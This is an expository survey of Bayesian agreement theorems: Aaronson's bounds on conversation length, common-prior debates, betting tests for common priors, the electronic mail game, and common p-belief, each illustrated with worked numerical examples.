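In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) recall their earlier proof that two agents can keep announcing different opinions, c and d, for any number of rounds before the agent announcing d suddenly adopts c.

They also prove that any finite sequence of probabilities, however erratic, could open a conversation between two rational agents with a common prior. The only restriction is that if one agent announces 0 or 1, the other must immediately agree. For example, the agents could announce 1/4 four times in a row between them, apparently agreeing, and then settle on 3/4.

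The proof builds the conversation backwards, starting from a model that already generates every announcement except the first. It adds two states to each of the first speaker's cells, one where the event happens and one where it doesn't, with weights that make the speaker's probability equal the required opening announcement in every cell. The opening announcement therefore reveals nothing. The second speaker can tell the added states from the old ones and would know in each added state whether the event happens, so would announce 0 or 1 there. Any second announcement strictly between 0 and 1 therefore rules out the added states, and the conversation continues as in the original model.

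An observer who has only the transcript of a conversation therefore cannot conclude from a long standoff that someone is irrational or that the priors differ. The theorem permits many transcripts because the prior and the partitions can be chosen to fit each one. An observer who also knew the prior and the partitions could check every line against them.

### Announcing a choice

Agents can also converge when they announce only what they would do. In the project decision from the previous section, the announcements "stop", "proceed" and "stop" left only states 1, 2 and 3 possible, and both agents then chose to stop the project. Agent 1's opening "stop" ruled out no states, whereas announcing the number 1/3 rules out states 7, 8 and 9. Both conversations still end with the same three states.

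Exchanging coarser messages does not always make up for the information they leave out. In the version where the payoff for proceeding was only 1, the agents learned nothing from each other's choices, but announcing their probabilities would have brought both to 1/3. Mossel and Tamuz observe that models that differ only in how much an action reveals can have widely different outcomes.

### How many messages approximate agreement takes

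The limit from counting cells is of little use for agents who know a lot, because an agent who knows the answers to n yes-or-no questions may have 2ⁿ cells. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson (2005) initially conjectured that the length of conversation needed to agree might explain why even honest, rational people disagree. He proved that it does not if they settle for approximate agreement.

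Two agents (ε, δ)-agree when their estimates of some quantity between 0 and 1 lie within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. Aaronson showed that two agents with a common prior who take turns announcing their estimates will (ε, δ)-agree after at most 1/(δε²) messages. This limit does not depend on the size of the state space, so it stays the same however much the agents know. For agreement within 1/4 with probability 3/4, the limit is 1/(1/4 × 1/16) = 64 messages. For agreement within 0.05 with probability 0.95, it is 8,000.

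The proof follows the average square of the latest estimate, taken over all the states, as the conversation proceeds.

1. Alice announces her estimate A, and Bob updates his own estimate to B. Bob now knows what Alice announced, so the average of B over all the states where she announces A is A itself.
2. The average of A × B is therefore equal to the average of A². Expanding (B − A)² then shows that the average of B² exceeds the average of A² by exactly the average of (B − A)².
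3. If the two do not yet (ε, δ)-agree, A and B differ by more than ε with probability greater than δ. The average of (B − A)² is then greater than δε².
4. Every message before agreement therefore raises the average square of the latest estimate by more than δε². Since the estimates lie between 0 and 1, this average can never exceed 1, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages.

A martingale is a sequence in which each value is the average of the possible next values. The proof uses the fact that a martingale confined between 0 and 1 cannot keep making large moves. In the nine-state example with the event {3, 4}, the average squared opinion is 2/27, 3/27, 4/27 and 4/27 on the four turns, and it stops rising once the agents agree.

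Step 1 implies that after Alice states her estimate, she should expect Bob's next estimate to equal it on average. Aaronson contrasts this with ordinary conversation, in which people would usually expect Bob to move only a little way towards her. Suppose Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5 per cent, and Alice replies that she puts it at 90 per cent. Bob's next estimate may be 85 or 95 per cent, depending on what else he knows, but Alice cannot predict whether it will be above or below hers. If she expects to persuade him only partially, the theorem's conditions are not met.

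An estimate is a real number, so a single one could contain an enormous amount of information. Aaronson also analysed two-bit messages to exclude this loophole. He imagines an observer, Charlie, who shares the prior and hears every message but has no private evidence. Alice and Bob can both work out Charlie's estimate, and each says only whether their own is well above it, well below it or close to it. The number of messages still grows in proportion to 1/(δε²), but the upper limit he proves is 3,072 times that quantity, or 196,608 messages for agreement within 1/4 with probability 3/4. He did not try to find the smallest multiple.

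Some conversations are almost as long as the first limit allows. Aaronson constructs a case in which Alice and Bob each hold a string of random bits, and how much each bit matters depends on the neighbouring bits in the other's string. When Alice's estimate reveals a bit, it resolves one disagreement and creates another of the same size. The agents keep disagreeing until they have gone through both strings. A different procedure would have brought them within ε of each other after two short messages. Each agent would send their first few bits with increasing amounts of random noise, so that the remaining disagreement fades out gradually.

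The probability 1 − δ in the guarantee is calculated from the agents' own prior. If that prior is badly wrong about the world, the true state may be one they considered unlikely, and they may still disagree there. Aaronson conjectures that in some problems, agreement within ε at every state would require exchanging a number of bits proportional to the total information the agents have. Agents can also nearly agree for many steps and then disagree sharply.

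### The computation behind each message

Even a short conversation is impractical if each message takes billions of years to work out. To update on an announcement, an agent must consider what the other would have said in every state, and n bits of knowledge can give 2ⁿ states. Aaronson therefore asks whether agents with limited computing power could imitate perfect Bayesian agents so well that a referee who knew all their evidence and read the transcript could not reliably tell the difference.

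He assumes that each agent can calculate the quantity of interest in any given state and can draw random states from either agent's probabilities given that agent's initial evidence. An agent can then estimate averages by sampling, but a tiny sampling error might push an estimate across a threshold and change the message. He therefore has the agents add a little random noise to every message, which hides such errors. Ideal agents who add this noise still reach (ε, δ)-agreement within 2/(δε²) messages.

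The number of samples and calculations needed for the imitation doesn't depend on n, but it grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶). For agreement within 1/4 with probability 3/4, that expression equals 4⁹, or 262,144. Aaronson acknowledges that the procedure is not practical but expects that it could be much improved.

He concludes that complexity is not a major barrier to agreement, and that researchers should return to asking why priors differ. The result on messages supports this well. The result on computation supports it less, because it shows only that the computation required need not grow with the amount the agents know. Actual people or machines may still disagree because it is hard to work out what another's opinion implies. The assumption that Alice can sample from Bob's probabilities is also demanding, because it presupposes the detailed knowledge of each other's possible evidence that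 all these theorems require.

### More than two agents

When three or more agents talk in pairs, the outcome depends on who talks to whom. Parikh and Krasucki studied this case in 1990. As Aaronson states their theorem, agents who share a prior and pass on their current estimates will all reach the same estimate after finitely many messages if a chain of communication leads from every agent to every other and every link is used again and again. Aaronson adds that, with a suitable order of messages, every pair among N agents can reach approximate agreement after a number of messages at most proportional to Nd²/(δε²), where d is the network's diameter (the largest number of links needed to get from one agent to another).

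Whether agents come to agree also depends on what their messages contain. With two agents, any decision rule that satisfies the sure-thing principle leads to agreement, but with three it may not. Suppose the state is a string of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2. Agent 1 knows the first and third digits and answers with the first. Agent 2 knows the first and second and answers with the second. Agent 3 knows the second and third and answers with the third. Agent 1 speaks only to agent 2, agent 2 only to agent 3, and agent 3 only to agent 1. Every message names a digit the listener already knows, so nobody learns anything, and the three can give different answers forever.

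The three agents can still all be following a single rule that satisfies the sure-thing principle. They never have the same information, and no set of states can be divided one way into cells where the rule always gives one answer and another way into cells where it always gives a different answer. If agent 2 also spoke to agent 1, agent 1 would learn the whole string and the disagreement would end.

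Estimates derived from a common prior cannot get stuck this way. Step 2 of Aaronson's proof shows that the average square of a listener's estimate is at least as high as that of the speaker's. If nobody in the circle is learning anything, these averages must all be equal, which is possible only if the estimates are equal too. Agreement on decisions requires further conditions. In *Awareness, belief, and communication reaching consensus*, Fukuda, Matsuhisa and Sasanuma (2004) look for conditions on the network under which pairwise talk leads to the same decisions.

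In *Efficient communication, common knowledge, and consensus*, Tsakas and Voorneveld show that when agents talk privately in pairs, their messages may not become common knowledge, even if every pair keeps talking. To fix this, they have each speaker pass on the latest message they know of from every other agent, along with their own.

Parikh and Krasucki suggested informally that a group might reach consensus without the consensus being common knowledge. According to *Common Knowledge and Consensus with Noisy Communication*, Parikh and Krasucki's model does not allow this, but Heifetz (1996), in *Comment on Consensus without Common Knowledge*, found a three-agent example by making the timing of messages part of the state. The noisy-communication paper generalises the point to private, unreliable messages. With such messages, no event can become common knowledge if it was not already, but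 under some assumptions the agents still reach consensus.

### When agreement is also accurate

Agents who converse may reach the same estimate without reaching the one they would hold if they pooled their information. The two people who each see one coin both start with a probability of 1/2 that the coins match, and they can announce it forever without finding out whether the coins do match. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) identifies a condition that rules out such cases.

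Here, an agent is accurate if its estimate is close, in average squared distance, to the pooled estimate. The value of evidence is how much it reduces the average squared error of an estimate. Two agents' signals are substitutes if Alice's evidence is worth no more to someone who already has Bob's than to someone who doesn't. The full condition, "rectangle substitutes", requires this to hold even after any news that narrows down Alice's possible signals, Bob's, or both, which is the kind of news a conversation delivers.

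The coins fail the test. Let the quantity be 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Someone who has seen neither coin estimates 1/2, with an average squared error of 1/4. Seeing only Alice's coin leaves the error at 1/4, so her evidence has no value by itself. For someone who has already seen Bob's coin, seeing hers reduces the error from 1/4 to 0, so her evidence has a value of 1/4. The signals are complements because they are informative only in combination.

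Frongillo and colleagues prove that agreement implies accuracy when the rectangle substitutes condition holds, whatever form the conversation took. If the average squared difference between the agents' estimates is at most 4ε, then each agent's average squared distance from the pooled estimate is at most 10ε^(1/3).

The proof divides the range of possible estimates into narrow intervals. When Alice and Bob nearly agree, their estimates usually fall in the same interval, so Bob would learn little from being told which interval Alice's estimate is in. The rest of Alice's evidence could only slightly move the estimate of an outsider who knew just the interval, because all her possible estimates there are close together. By the substitutes condition, that remaining evidence is worth no more to Bob than to the outsider. Neither the interval nor the remaining evidence would change Bob's estimate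 much, so he must already be near the pooled estimate.

The guarantee is numerically weak. A squared distance between two numbers from 0 to 1 cannot exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.001. To ensure an average squared distance of at most 0.01, or a typical error of about 0.1, ε must be at most one billionth. The agents' estimates would then typically differ by about 0.00006. Agents may do much better than this worst case, but the theorem does not show that agents who only roughly agree are accurate.

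The substitutes condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the nine-state example with the event {3, 4}, agent 1's evidence is worth 2/81 on its own and 3/81 to someone who already has agent 2's. The signals are therefore not substitutes, but the conversation still ends at the pooled estimate in every state. At state 1, for example, pooling the evidence and exchanging announcements both leave states 1, 2 and 3.

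Frongillo and colleagues extend the result in two ways. If signals violate the condition by at most a small amount, the guarantee weakens by the same amount. The accuracy guarantee also extends to other measures of distance. Under squared distance, two people who put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a hundred and one in ten billion are in close agreement. A measure such as Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is sensitive to ratios between probabilities, treats them as far apart, and a version of the theorem covers that case too.

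Whether the two doctors meet the condition depends on how the scan and the blood results are related. If both are imperfect signs of the same tumour, each will often be less useful to someone who has the other, so close agreement may be good evidence that the doctors have little left to learn from each other. If the blood results change what a shadow on the scan means, the doctors may agree exactly and still need to look at both.

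## The common-prior assumption: defences, objections and what happens without it

Two agents with different priors can share a goal and all their evidence and still choose differently. Suppose they face the project decision again, in which proceeding is worthwhile when the probability of E is above 0.4. Agent 1 starts with a probability of 1/2 for E (odds of 1:1), and agent 2 starts with 1/10 (odds of 1:9). Both read the same report, which each considers three times as likely if E is true as if it is false, so conditioning on it multiplies each agent's odds by three. Agent 1's probability rises to 3/4 (odds of 3:1) and agent 2's to 1/4 (odds of 3:9), so only agent 1 proceeds.

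Agent 1 expects to gain 1.75 by proceeding, so it proceeds. Agent 2 expects to lose 0.75 by proceeding, so it stops. The two priors, the report and both choices can all be common knowledge. Talking does not resolve the disagreement, because agent 2 could already predict that agent 1 would announce 3/4. Without new evidence, the agents can disagree indefinitely, even though both have conditioned correctly.

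These agents have neither a common prior nor a common decision rule, so the agreement theorems do not cover them. How far the theorems apply to real disagreements therefore depends partly on whether rational agents must start from the same prior.

### Whether information must explain every difference in belief

The common-prior assumption is also known as the Harsanyi doctrine, after the economist John Harsanyi, who defended it in 1968. As Aumann reports the argument, people who have always received the same information have no rational basis for holding different probabilities. On this view, agent 2's odds of 1:9 must reflect either information that agent 1 has not seen or a mistake.

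Aumann conceded that his theorem might count as evidence against Harsanyi's common-prior assumption, since people who respect each other's opinions still disagree about probabilities. But he suggested that such people may suspect each other of systematic biases, like those Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had documented. This reply protects the assumption for ideal agents, but it also makes the assumption hard to test by looking at ordinary disagreement.

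Aumann (1987) gave a fuller defence in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*. He described the common prior as the only part of his model that does not follow from the Bayesian approach itself. He asked why economists let each person have their own utilities but not their own probabilities. He answered that utilities express tastes, which are personal, whereas people criticise each other for wishful thinking and try to make unbiased estimates. They also ask experts for advice on probabilities, but would not ask them what their tastes should be. The point about experts is weaker than it looks, because an expert's information would be useful even to someone with a different prior.

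Aumann also had practical reasons. In a model with a common prior, differences in probability reflect only differences in information, so an economist can study the effects of information alone. Without a common prior, the predictions become much weaker. He gives a two-player game in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Each player has a safe action, and if both take it, the first player wins 1 from the second. With different priors, both can instead abandon the safe actions and gamble 9 on whether their remaining choices match. If each is two-thirds sure of winning, each expects to gain

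(2/3 × 9) − (1/3 × 9) = 3,

although their actual gains must add up to zero. Aumann thought such results too inconclusive to be useful. That is a reason for modellers to prefer common priors, but it is not evidence that people have them.

Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, took up Aumann's question of why economists accept personal utilities but not personal probabilities. His argument from public disagreement, mentioned earlier, works only if the people who disagree meet the theorem's other conditions, and Lederman's list of unstated conditions makes that doubtful.

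The economist Faruk Gul (1998) questioned whether the common-prior assumption has a clear meaning. *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* distinguishes two readings of Aumann's model. On the first, the states only encode what each agent now believes about the world and about the others' beliefs. There was then no earlier stage at which the agents had no private information, so it is meaningless to say that they shared a prior at that stage. On the second, the earlier stage was real, but Gul calls this reading distinctively non-Bayesian and still finds the common prior problematic. The agents would also need prior beliefs about their own future actions.

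Aumann published a reply in the same year. *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (Hanson 2006) summarises Aumann's position as the claim that common knowledge of rationality implies common priors, because rational agents with the same information should have the same beliefs. This restates Harsanyi's principle, so it will not persuade anyone who thinks that rationality requires only coherent probabilities and correct conditioning.

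### Where priors come from

Hanson offers a different argument for common priors. An agent's prior must have a cause, such as genes, upbringing or training, and the agent can have beliefs about that cause. In a simple case from *Why Common Priors* (Hanson 2001), two Bayesians must have the same prior if they believe that the process behind their priors was just as likely to have given each of them the other's prior.

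The two agents in the example show why. Suppose both know that a coin toss decided which of them would start at 1/2 and which at 1/10. The toss had nothing to do with E, so agent 1 should think E equally likely whichever way the coin landed. But agent 1 assigns E a probability of 1/2, and would have assigned it 1/10 if the coin had landed the other way. To keep its prior, agent 1 would have to believe that it would have started lower only in circumstances where E was less likely, and that differences in agent 2's prior had no such connection with E. Agent 2 would have to believe the reverse, so the agents would disagree about the origins of their priors as well as about E.

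In *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson asks readers to imagine learning that someone had just used a probe to make random changes to their brain. Few people would still trust the resulting beliefs. A prior that came from accidents of birth seems open to a similar doubt, even though those accidents happened long ago.

Hanson's argument does not prove that all rational agents share a prior. It shows what two agents must believe about themselves and each other if they keep different priors knowingly. Sometimes they can check those beliefs. If the two doctors trained at different medical schools, they can compare how often each school's graduates make correct predictions. But the agents may also have different priors about what makes a source of priors reliable, and the argument does not force these to match. Someone who accepts only the standard rules of probability can also deny that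 a prior has to fit one's beliefs about its origin. (A later section considers whether language models, which come from similar training processes, share a prior.)

In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Tyler Cowen and Hanson claimed that most human disagreement is not honest. They mainly meant that people trust their own reasoning over other people's in a way they would criticise in anyone else, not that people lie. In a passage that Econlib (2015) quotes, they acknowledge that Aumann's theorem needs strong assumptions, but add that similar results hold under weaker ones. Their explanation is that anyone trying to estimate the truth should realise that they may be wrong and that others may know things they do not.

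One reader of the Econlib post argued that the right conclusion to draw was that the disputants had different priors, not that they were dishonest. Another answered that today's prior is yesterday's posterior, so two people who disagree honestly today must already have had different priors yesterday, and so on back to conception, when neither knew anything. The second reader admitted that many people do not accept that everyone has the same prior at conception. Without that premise, different priors at conception can explain the disagreement without dishonesty.

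The post itself points to another limit, using Winston Smith in George Orwell's *1984*. Winston wonders whether he must be the mad one because his interrogator seems to have considered everything Winston could think of. The post objects that Aumann's theorem applies only if both men are rational in the required way, and that the interrogator's use of torture counts against his credibility. A person can therefore decline to defer for honest reasons, such as doubting that the other person is reasoning well or trying to find the truth. Cowen and Hanson's charge is strongest where two people have similar training and track records, and each still favours their own judgement only because it is theirs.

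### Testing for a common prior with bets

Gul's objection leaves open how anyone can tell whether agents have a common prior if there was no earlier stage, or if nobody can observe it. *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information* (Bonanno and Nehring, 1996) answers such objections by restating the assumption in terms of the agents' current beliefs. The best-known restatement uses bets.

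A bet assigns each agent a gain or loss in every state, with the amounts in each state adding up to zero. In a model with finitely many states, the agents have a common prior if and only if no bet gives every agent a positive expected gain in every state. In *Common Priors and Uncommon Priors*, Hellman (2012) credits Morris with the proof for finite models and Feinberg with an independent proof for a wider class, and recommends Samet's proof as the most accessible.

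One direction follows from Aumann's averaging argument. If an agent expects to gain from a bet in every cell of its information partition, it must also expect to gain under any prior it could have had. Two agents with the same prior therefore cannot both expect to win money from each other.

The other direction relies on the fact that an agent's current beliefs fix the relative probabilities of the states within each cell, but not the prior probability of each cell. Each agent therefore has a set of possible priors, made up of all the weighted averages of its posteriors. If two agents' sets do not overlap, a geometric argument shows that some quantity has an expectation above a number c under every prior in one set and below c under every prior in the other. Both agents would then expect to gain from a bet in which one pays the other that quantity minus c.

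The agents who read the same report can make such a bet. Agent 1 can buy a ticket from agent 2 that pays 1 if E is true, at a price of 1/2. Agent 1 values the ticket at 3/4 and agent 2 values it at 1/4, so each expects to gain 1/4.

Agents can also start with different priors and end up with beliefs that could have come from a common one. Hellman gives an example with eight states. Agent 1's prior gives 1/9 to each of states 1 to 6 and 1/6 to states 7 and 8. Agent 2's prior gives 1/16 to each of the first four states and 3/16 to each of the last four. Agent 1's cells are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8}, and agent 2's are {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6, 7, 8}. After learning its cell, each agent considers the states in it equally likely. These are the posteriors they would have had if both had started by giving every state 1/8. So if their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities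 must be equal, even though the agents' priors were different.

Samet found another test for a common prior, which also identifies the prior if there is one. Hellman illustrates it with a story about Adam and Eve. Someone asks Eve what return she expects on a stock, then asks Adam what he expects Eve's answer to be, then asks Eve what she expects Adam to say to that, and so on. A second series of questions starts with Adam. In a finite model where the common-knowledge cell is the whole space, a common prior exists exactly when the two series of answers approach the same number for every quantity. That number is the quantity's expectation under the common prior. In the nine-state example with the event {3, 4}, both series would approach 2/9.

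### Why a common prior discourages trade

Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey had applied the first half of the betting result to markets in 1982. Their no-trade theorem implies that if traders share a prior and have already made every exchange that suits their circumstances, such as buying insurance, private information that arrives later gives them no reason to trade. If Ann offers Ben a share for 50, Ben should ask what she knows that makes her want to sell. Hellman explains that once it is common knowledge that both want the deal, they have the same expectation of the share's value, and neither can expect to profit at the other's expense.

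Much actual trade is hard to reconcile with this result, but such trade does not prove that traders have different priors. Some traders need cash or want to reduce a risk, and others misjudge what an offer reveals. Similarly, a refusal to bet does not prove that two people share a prior. Morris, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information*, studies two people who have different priors and private information. Each will bet on an event at good enough odds, and against it at good enough odds, but will do neither at odds in between, because the other person's acceptance may reflect private information.

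Agents with a shared goal have even less reason to bet, since they receive the same payoff in every state. But an observer could still use the betting result to test whether their stated beliefs are consistent with a common prior. If it is common knowledge that the two doctors would both expect to gain from taking opposite sides of a hypothetical bet on a patient's recovery, their beliefs cannot have come from a common prior.

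### How much disagreement a small difference allows

Whether a common prior is a demanding condition depends on how the agents' information fits together. Suppose the two people with the coins look at one coin each. Ann now thinks the coins match with probability 0.6, whichever side she sees, while Ben thinks the probability is 0.5, whichever side he sees. Write HT for heads on Ann's coin and tails on Ben's. To fit Ann's beliefs, a common prior must make HH 1.5 times as likely as HT, and TT 1.5 times as likely as TH. To fit Ben's, it must make HT as likely as TT, and TH as likely as HH. HH must then be 1.5 times as likely as TT, which must be 1.5 times as likely as HH. That would make HH 2.25 times as likely as itself, so no common prior can fit both people's beliefs.

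No such conflict can arise if the partitions form a chain instead of a loop. Suppose there are four states, and agent 1's cells are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, while agent 2's are {1}, {2, 3} and {4}. Agent 1's beliefs fix the ratio of the probabilities of states 1 and 2, and of states 3 and 4. Agent 2's beliefs fix the ratio for states 2 and 3. As long as each agent gives every state in its cell some probability, these three ratios always determine a common prior.

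In a chapter he wrote with Samet, Hellman proves a general version. If two agents' common-knowledge cell is the whole space and their partitions together have one more cell than there are states, a common prior exists whatever their posteriors. With fewer cells, an arbitrarily small change in the agents' beliefs can destroy a common prior. The nine-state example has only six cells, so its common prior is fragile in this sense.

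Economists sometimes defend the common-prior assumption by arguing that without it a model can produce almost any outcome. Hellman's chapter on "almost common priors" shows that small departures from the assumption have limited effects on what agents can agree to disagree about. He measures how far two agents are from having a common prior by their prior distance, δ. To find it, he takes the closest pair of priors consistent with their current beliefs, one for each agent. δ is the largest difference between the probabilities that these two priors give to the same event. If the agents' probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities can differ by at most δ.

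After the agents with different priors read the report, δ is 1/2, which equals the gap between 3/4 and 1/4. A similar limit applies to bets. If no one can win or lose more than 1, no bet lets both agents always expect to gain more than δ. Hellman notes that if δ is below one billionth, a bet from which both expect to gain more than a few pennies may require stakes of billions of dollars.

However, two agents with close priors may disagree widely once evidence arrives. Suppose both give an event F a probability of 0.001, but agent 1 gives E a probability of 0.9 if F happens, while agent 2 gives it 0.1. If they agree about everything else, their priors differ by at most 0.0008 on any event. If they then learn publicly that F has happened, their probabilities for E become 0.9 and 0.1. The common-knowledge cell is now F, and the distance between their priors conditional on F is 0.8. Close agreement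 on familiar cases is therefore weak evidence about what two agents will think in a situation that both considered very unlikely.

In *Agreeing to Disagree with Lexicographic Prior Beliefs*, Bach and Perea model agents that each have a ranked list of priors. An agent turns to a lower prior when the higher ones assigned zero probability to what it has learned. They show that agents can have common knowledge of completely opposed posteriors even if their priors differ only slightly and at a single level, however far down the list.

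### When shared evidence brings opinions together

Agents with different priors can still learn from each other's announcements if they know each other's priors. An agent that hears odds of 3:1 on an event E from someone who started at 1:1 can work out that the speaker's evidence was three times as likely if E is true as if E is false. A listener who does not know the speaker's prior cannot tell whether the speaker saw that evidence or started at 3:1 and saw nothing. *Public Disagreement* (Sethi and Yildiz, 2009) models people with different priors who keep announcing their beliefs until those beliefs become public. If the priors are correlated, so that each person's own prior is a clue to the others', the announcements eventually reveal all the private information.

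More public evidence may close the gap. In the 1987 paper, Aumann recalls that Savage liked to point out that all "reasonable" priors lead to similar conclusions after enough observations. Suppose the two agents then read further independent reports, each three times as likely if E is true as if it is false.

| Reports read | Agent 1's probability | Agent 2's probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
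| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

Agent 1's odds are always nine times agent 2's, so agent 2 is always two reports behind. The first report widens the gap between their probabilities, and later ones narrow it. After the second report, both probabilities exceed the threshold of 0.4, so both agents proceed, although their probabilities still differ by 0.4.

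David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem about such convergence in 1962. In it, two agents watch the same endless series of observations. If agent 2 gives positive probability to every event that agent 1 does, then agent 1 should be certain that their forecasts of all future observations will eventually become almost identical. The requirement matters because conditioning can never raise a probability of zero, so an agent that ruled E out at the start would still assign it zero after any number of reports.

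The theorem concerns forecasts of what the agents will observe, and they may never observe E itself. *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2006) models two people who see the same signals but are unsure how to interpret them. The two may never agree, even after infinitely many signals, and the signals can push their opinions further apart.

Suppose the two agents now read an endless series of reviews of the project, without knowing how reliable the reviewers are. In the long run, 70 per cent of the reviews are favourable. A good project might get this result from fairly reliable reviewers, or a bad one from overly generous reviewers. If both agents consider this percentage three times likelier for a good project than for a bad one, the whole series is no stronger evidence than a single report was in the original example. Starting from 1/2 and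 1/10, they end at 3/4 and 1/4. More reviews would not change these probabilities, because the reviews reveal only the long-run percentage, which both agents already know.

Evidence of the reviewers' reliability would help, such as their record on earlier projects whose results are now known. But in later work, Acemoglu and colleagues find that in some models even a vanishingly small amount of uncertainty about the signals leads to significant disagreement in the long run. The two agents can therefore give the same forecast for every future review while one still favours proceeding and the other still favours stopping.

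## The common-knowledge assumption: what survives when it holds only approximately

In the nine-state example, two agents share a prior and know each other's probabilities but still disagree, because those probabilities are not common knowledge. Agents who depend on messages that might get lost can never make their probabilities common knowledge. The agreement theorems would have little bearing on such agents unless some weaker condition that they can meet also kept their opinions close.

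### Confirmations that are never enough

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein 1989) describes two players who must coordinate when only one of them learns which game they are playing. *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin 1996) retells the game as an older puzzle about two generals camped on hills above an enemy. The first general learns whether the enemy is prepared. If the enemy is unprepared, he sends a messenger to tell the second general, who sends back a confirmation. The first general then confirms that he received it, and so on until a messenger gets lost.

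A general who holds back gets 0. One who attacks gets 1 if the enemy is unprepared and the other general attacks too, but otherwise loses a large amount, say 10. Suppose the enemy is prepared with probability 1/5, and each messenger gets lost with probability 1/100.

Suppose the second general has received two messages. The first general cannot rule out that the second message got lost. If it had, the second general could not rule out that his only confirmation got lost. If that had happened, the first general could not rule out that his first message never arrived, in which case the second general would think the enemy might be prepared. Each delivered message adds a step to this reasoning, but the last step is always that the second general thinks the enemy might be prepared. It therefore never becomes common knowledge that the enemy is unprepared.

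Given the payoffs, this remote doubt is enough to keep both generals from attacking. A second general who receives nothing is about 96 per cent sure that the enemy is prepared, so he holds back. A first general who has sent a message and heard nothing knows that either his message or the reply got lost. His message is slightly more likely to have been lost, so he thinks it more likely than not that the second general will hold back. He would lose about 4.5 on average by attacking, so he holds back too. A second general who has received only one message is in a similar position, since his confirmation has probably not arrived. The same argument applies after any number of messages, so neither general ever attacks. If the enemy's unpreparedness were common knowledge, each would be willing to attack as long as he expected the other to. Rubinstein concludes that even when many statements of the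 form "I know that you know that I know" are true, the players' position can be very different from common knowledge.

Morris (2000), in *Faulty Communication*, finds that the conclusion still holds when messages are timed more realistically. It also holds for larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all together.

*Uncommon Knowledge*, Lederman's doctoral thesis, calls the parallel conclusion about the generals absurd. In its example, the generals tell their king that they weren't ready to attack because they had exchanged only seventeen messages. *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* (Lederman 2017) attributes the conclusion to the assumption that the generals' rationality is itself common knowledge. Each step of the argument requires one general to be sure that the other has followed all the earlier steps. With the payoffs above, a general who knows the enemy is unprepared should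 attack if he thinks the probability that the other will attack is above 10/11. After seventeen messages, he might well expect the other general to think they had exchanged enough to attack.

It also matters that the generals do not fully share the same goals, since a general who stays in camp loses nothing when the other attacks alone. Morris and Shin show that coordination is easy if both can be relied on to follow the plan with the best joint payoff. Under that plan, the first general attacks whenever the enemy is unprepared, and the second attacks if he has received at least one message. They then attack together 99 per cent of the times that the enemy is unprepared.

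If both generals received the same payoff, and both lost 10 whenever an attack failed, neither would want to depart from this plan. A first general who had heard no confirmation would expect to lose about 4.5 by attacking but about 5 by holding back, because the second general may have received the message and be about to attack alone. A shared goal therefore blocks the argument for inaction. It does not guarantee coordination, because neither general has a reason to attack if he expects the other never to.

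### Common p-belief

In 1989, Monderer and Samet proposed a weaker standard than common knowledge, called common p-belief. An agent p-believes an event if it assigns the event a probability of at least p. An event is p-evident if every agent p-believes it whenever it happens. An event E is common p-belief at a state if the state belongs to some p-evident event, and every agent p-believes E whenever that event happens.

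The generals' messages don't meet this standard even for p = 1/2. If some event were 1/2-evident and ruled out a prepared enemy, it would contain a state with the fewest messages. In that state, one general thinks it more likely than not that his last message was lost, in which case the true state has fewer messages and lies outside the event. He therefore gives the event a probability below 1/2, so it can't be 1/2-evident.

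Sending the news through a mediator works much better than having the generals exchange confirmations. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* shows that when a mediator informs both players symmetrically, they can coordinate on the riskier, more rewarding action if messages fail rarely enough. Suppose the mediator sends each general one message, and each message fails independently with probability 1/100. A general who receives his is 99 per cent sure that the other has received one too. When both messages arrive, neither general knows that the other has the news, but it is common 0.99-belief, which no number of confirmations could achieve.

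Monderer and Samet showed that if agents with a common prior have common p-belief of their posteriors for an event, those posteriors can differ by at most 2(1 − p). Neeman later halved this bound to 1 − p, and *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (Pacuit and Yang, 2025) states the result in that form. At p = 0.95, the original bound allows a gap of 0.10 and the improved bound allows 0.05. At p = 1, the gap must be zero, as in Aumann's theorem.

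The proof extends Aumann's averaging argument. Let P be the prior (p is the threshold), and let r₁ and r₂ be the two posteriors for E.

1. Let C be the event that the posteriors are common p-belief. Let B₁ be the union of agent 1's cells in which it p-believes C, and define B₂ similarly for agent 2. C lies inside both.
2. Agent 1's posterior is r₁ in every cell of B₁, so P(E | B₁) = r₁. The same averaging gives P(C | B₁) ≥ p.
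3. Let x = P(E | C). C makes up at least a fraction p of B₁, and in the rest of B₁ the event E may happen always, never or sometimes. So r₁ lies between px and px + (1 − p).
4. The same limits apply to r₂, so the two posteriors differ by at most 1 − p.

In a simple example that reaches the limit, there are 21 equally likely states. Agent 1's cells are {1, …, 20} and {21}, and agent 2's are {1, …, 19, 21} and {20}. The event is {1, …, 9, 20} and the true state is 1. Agent 1's posterior is 10/20, or 0.50, and agent 2's is 9/20, or 0.45. The posteriors have these values at each of the first 19 states, and both agents give those states a total probability of 0.95, so the posteriors are common 0.95-belief.

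Agents with close probabilities can still make different choices. In the project decision, proceeding is worthwhile when the probability of success is above 0.4, so agents with probabilities of 0.38 and 0.42 would choose differently even though the gap is within the bound. But each would expect to lose only 0.1 by adopting the other's choice.

Common p-belief is also the relevant standard for many strategic problems. Morris and Shin report that in games with finitely many players and actions, players who could coordinate with common knowledge of the game can approximately coordinate if they have common p-belief of it for p close enough to 1. This approximate coordination also requires such common p-belief.

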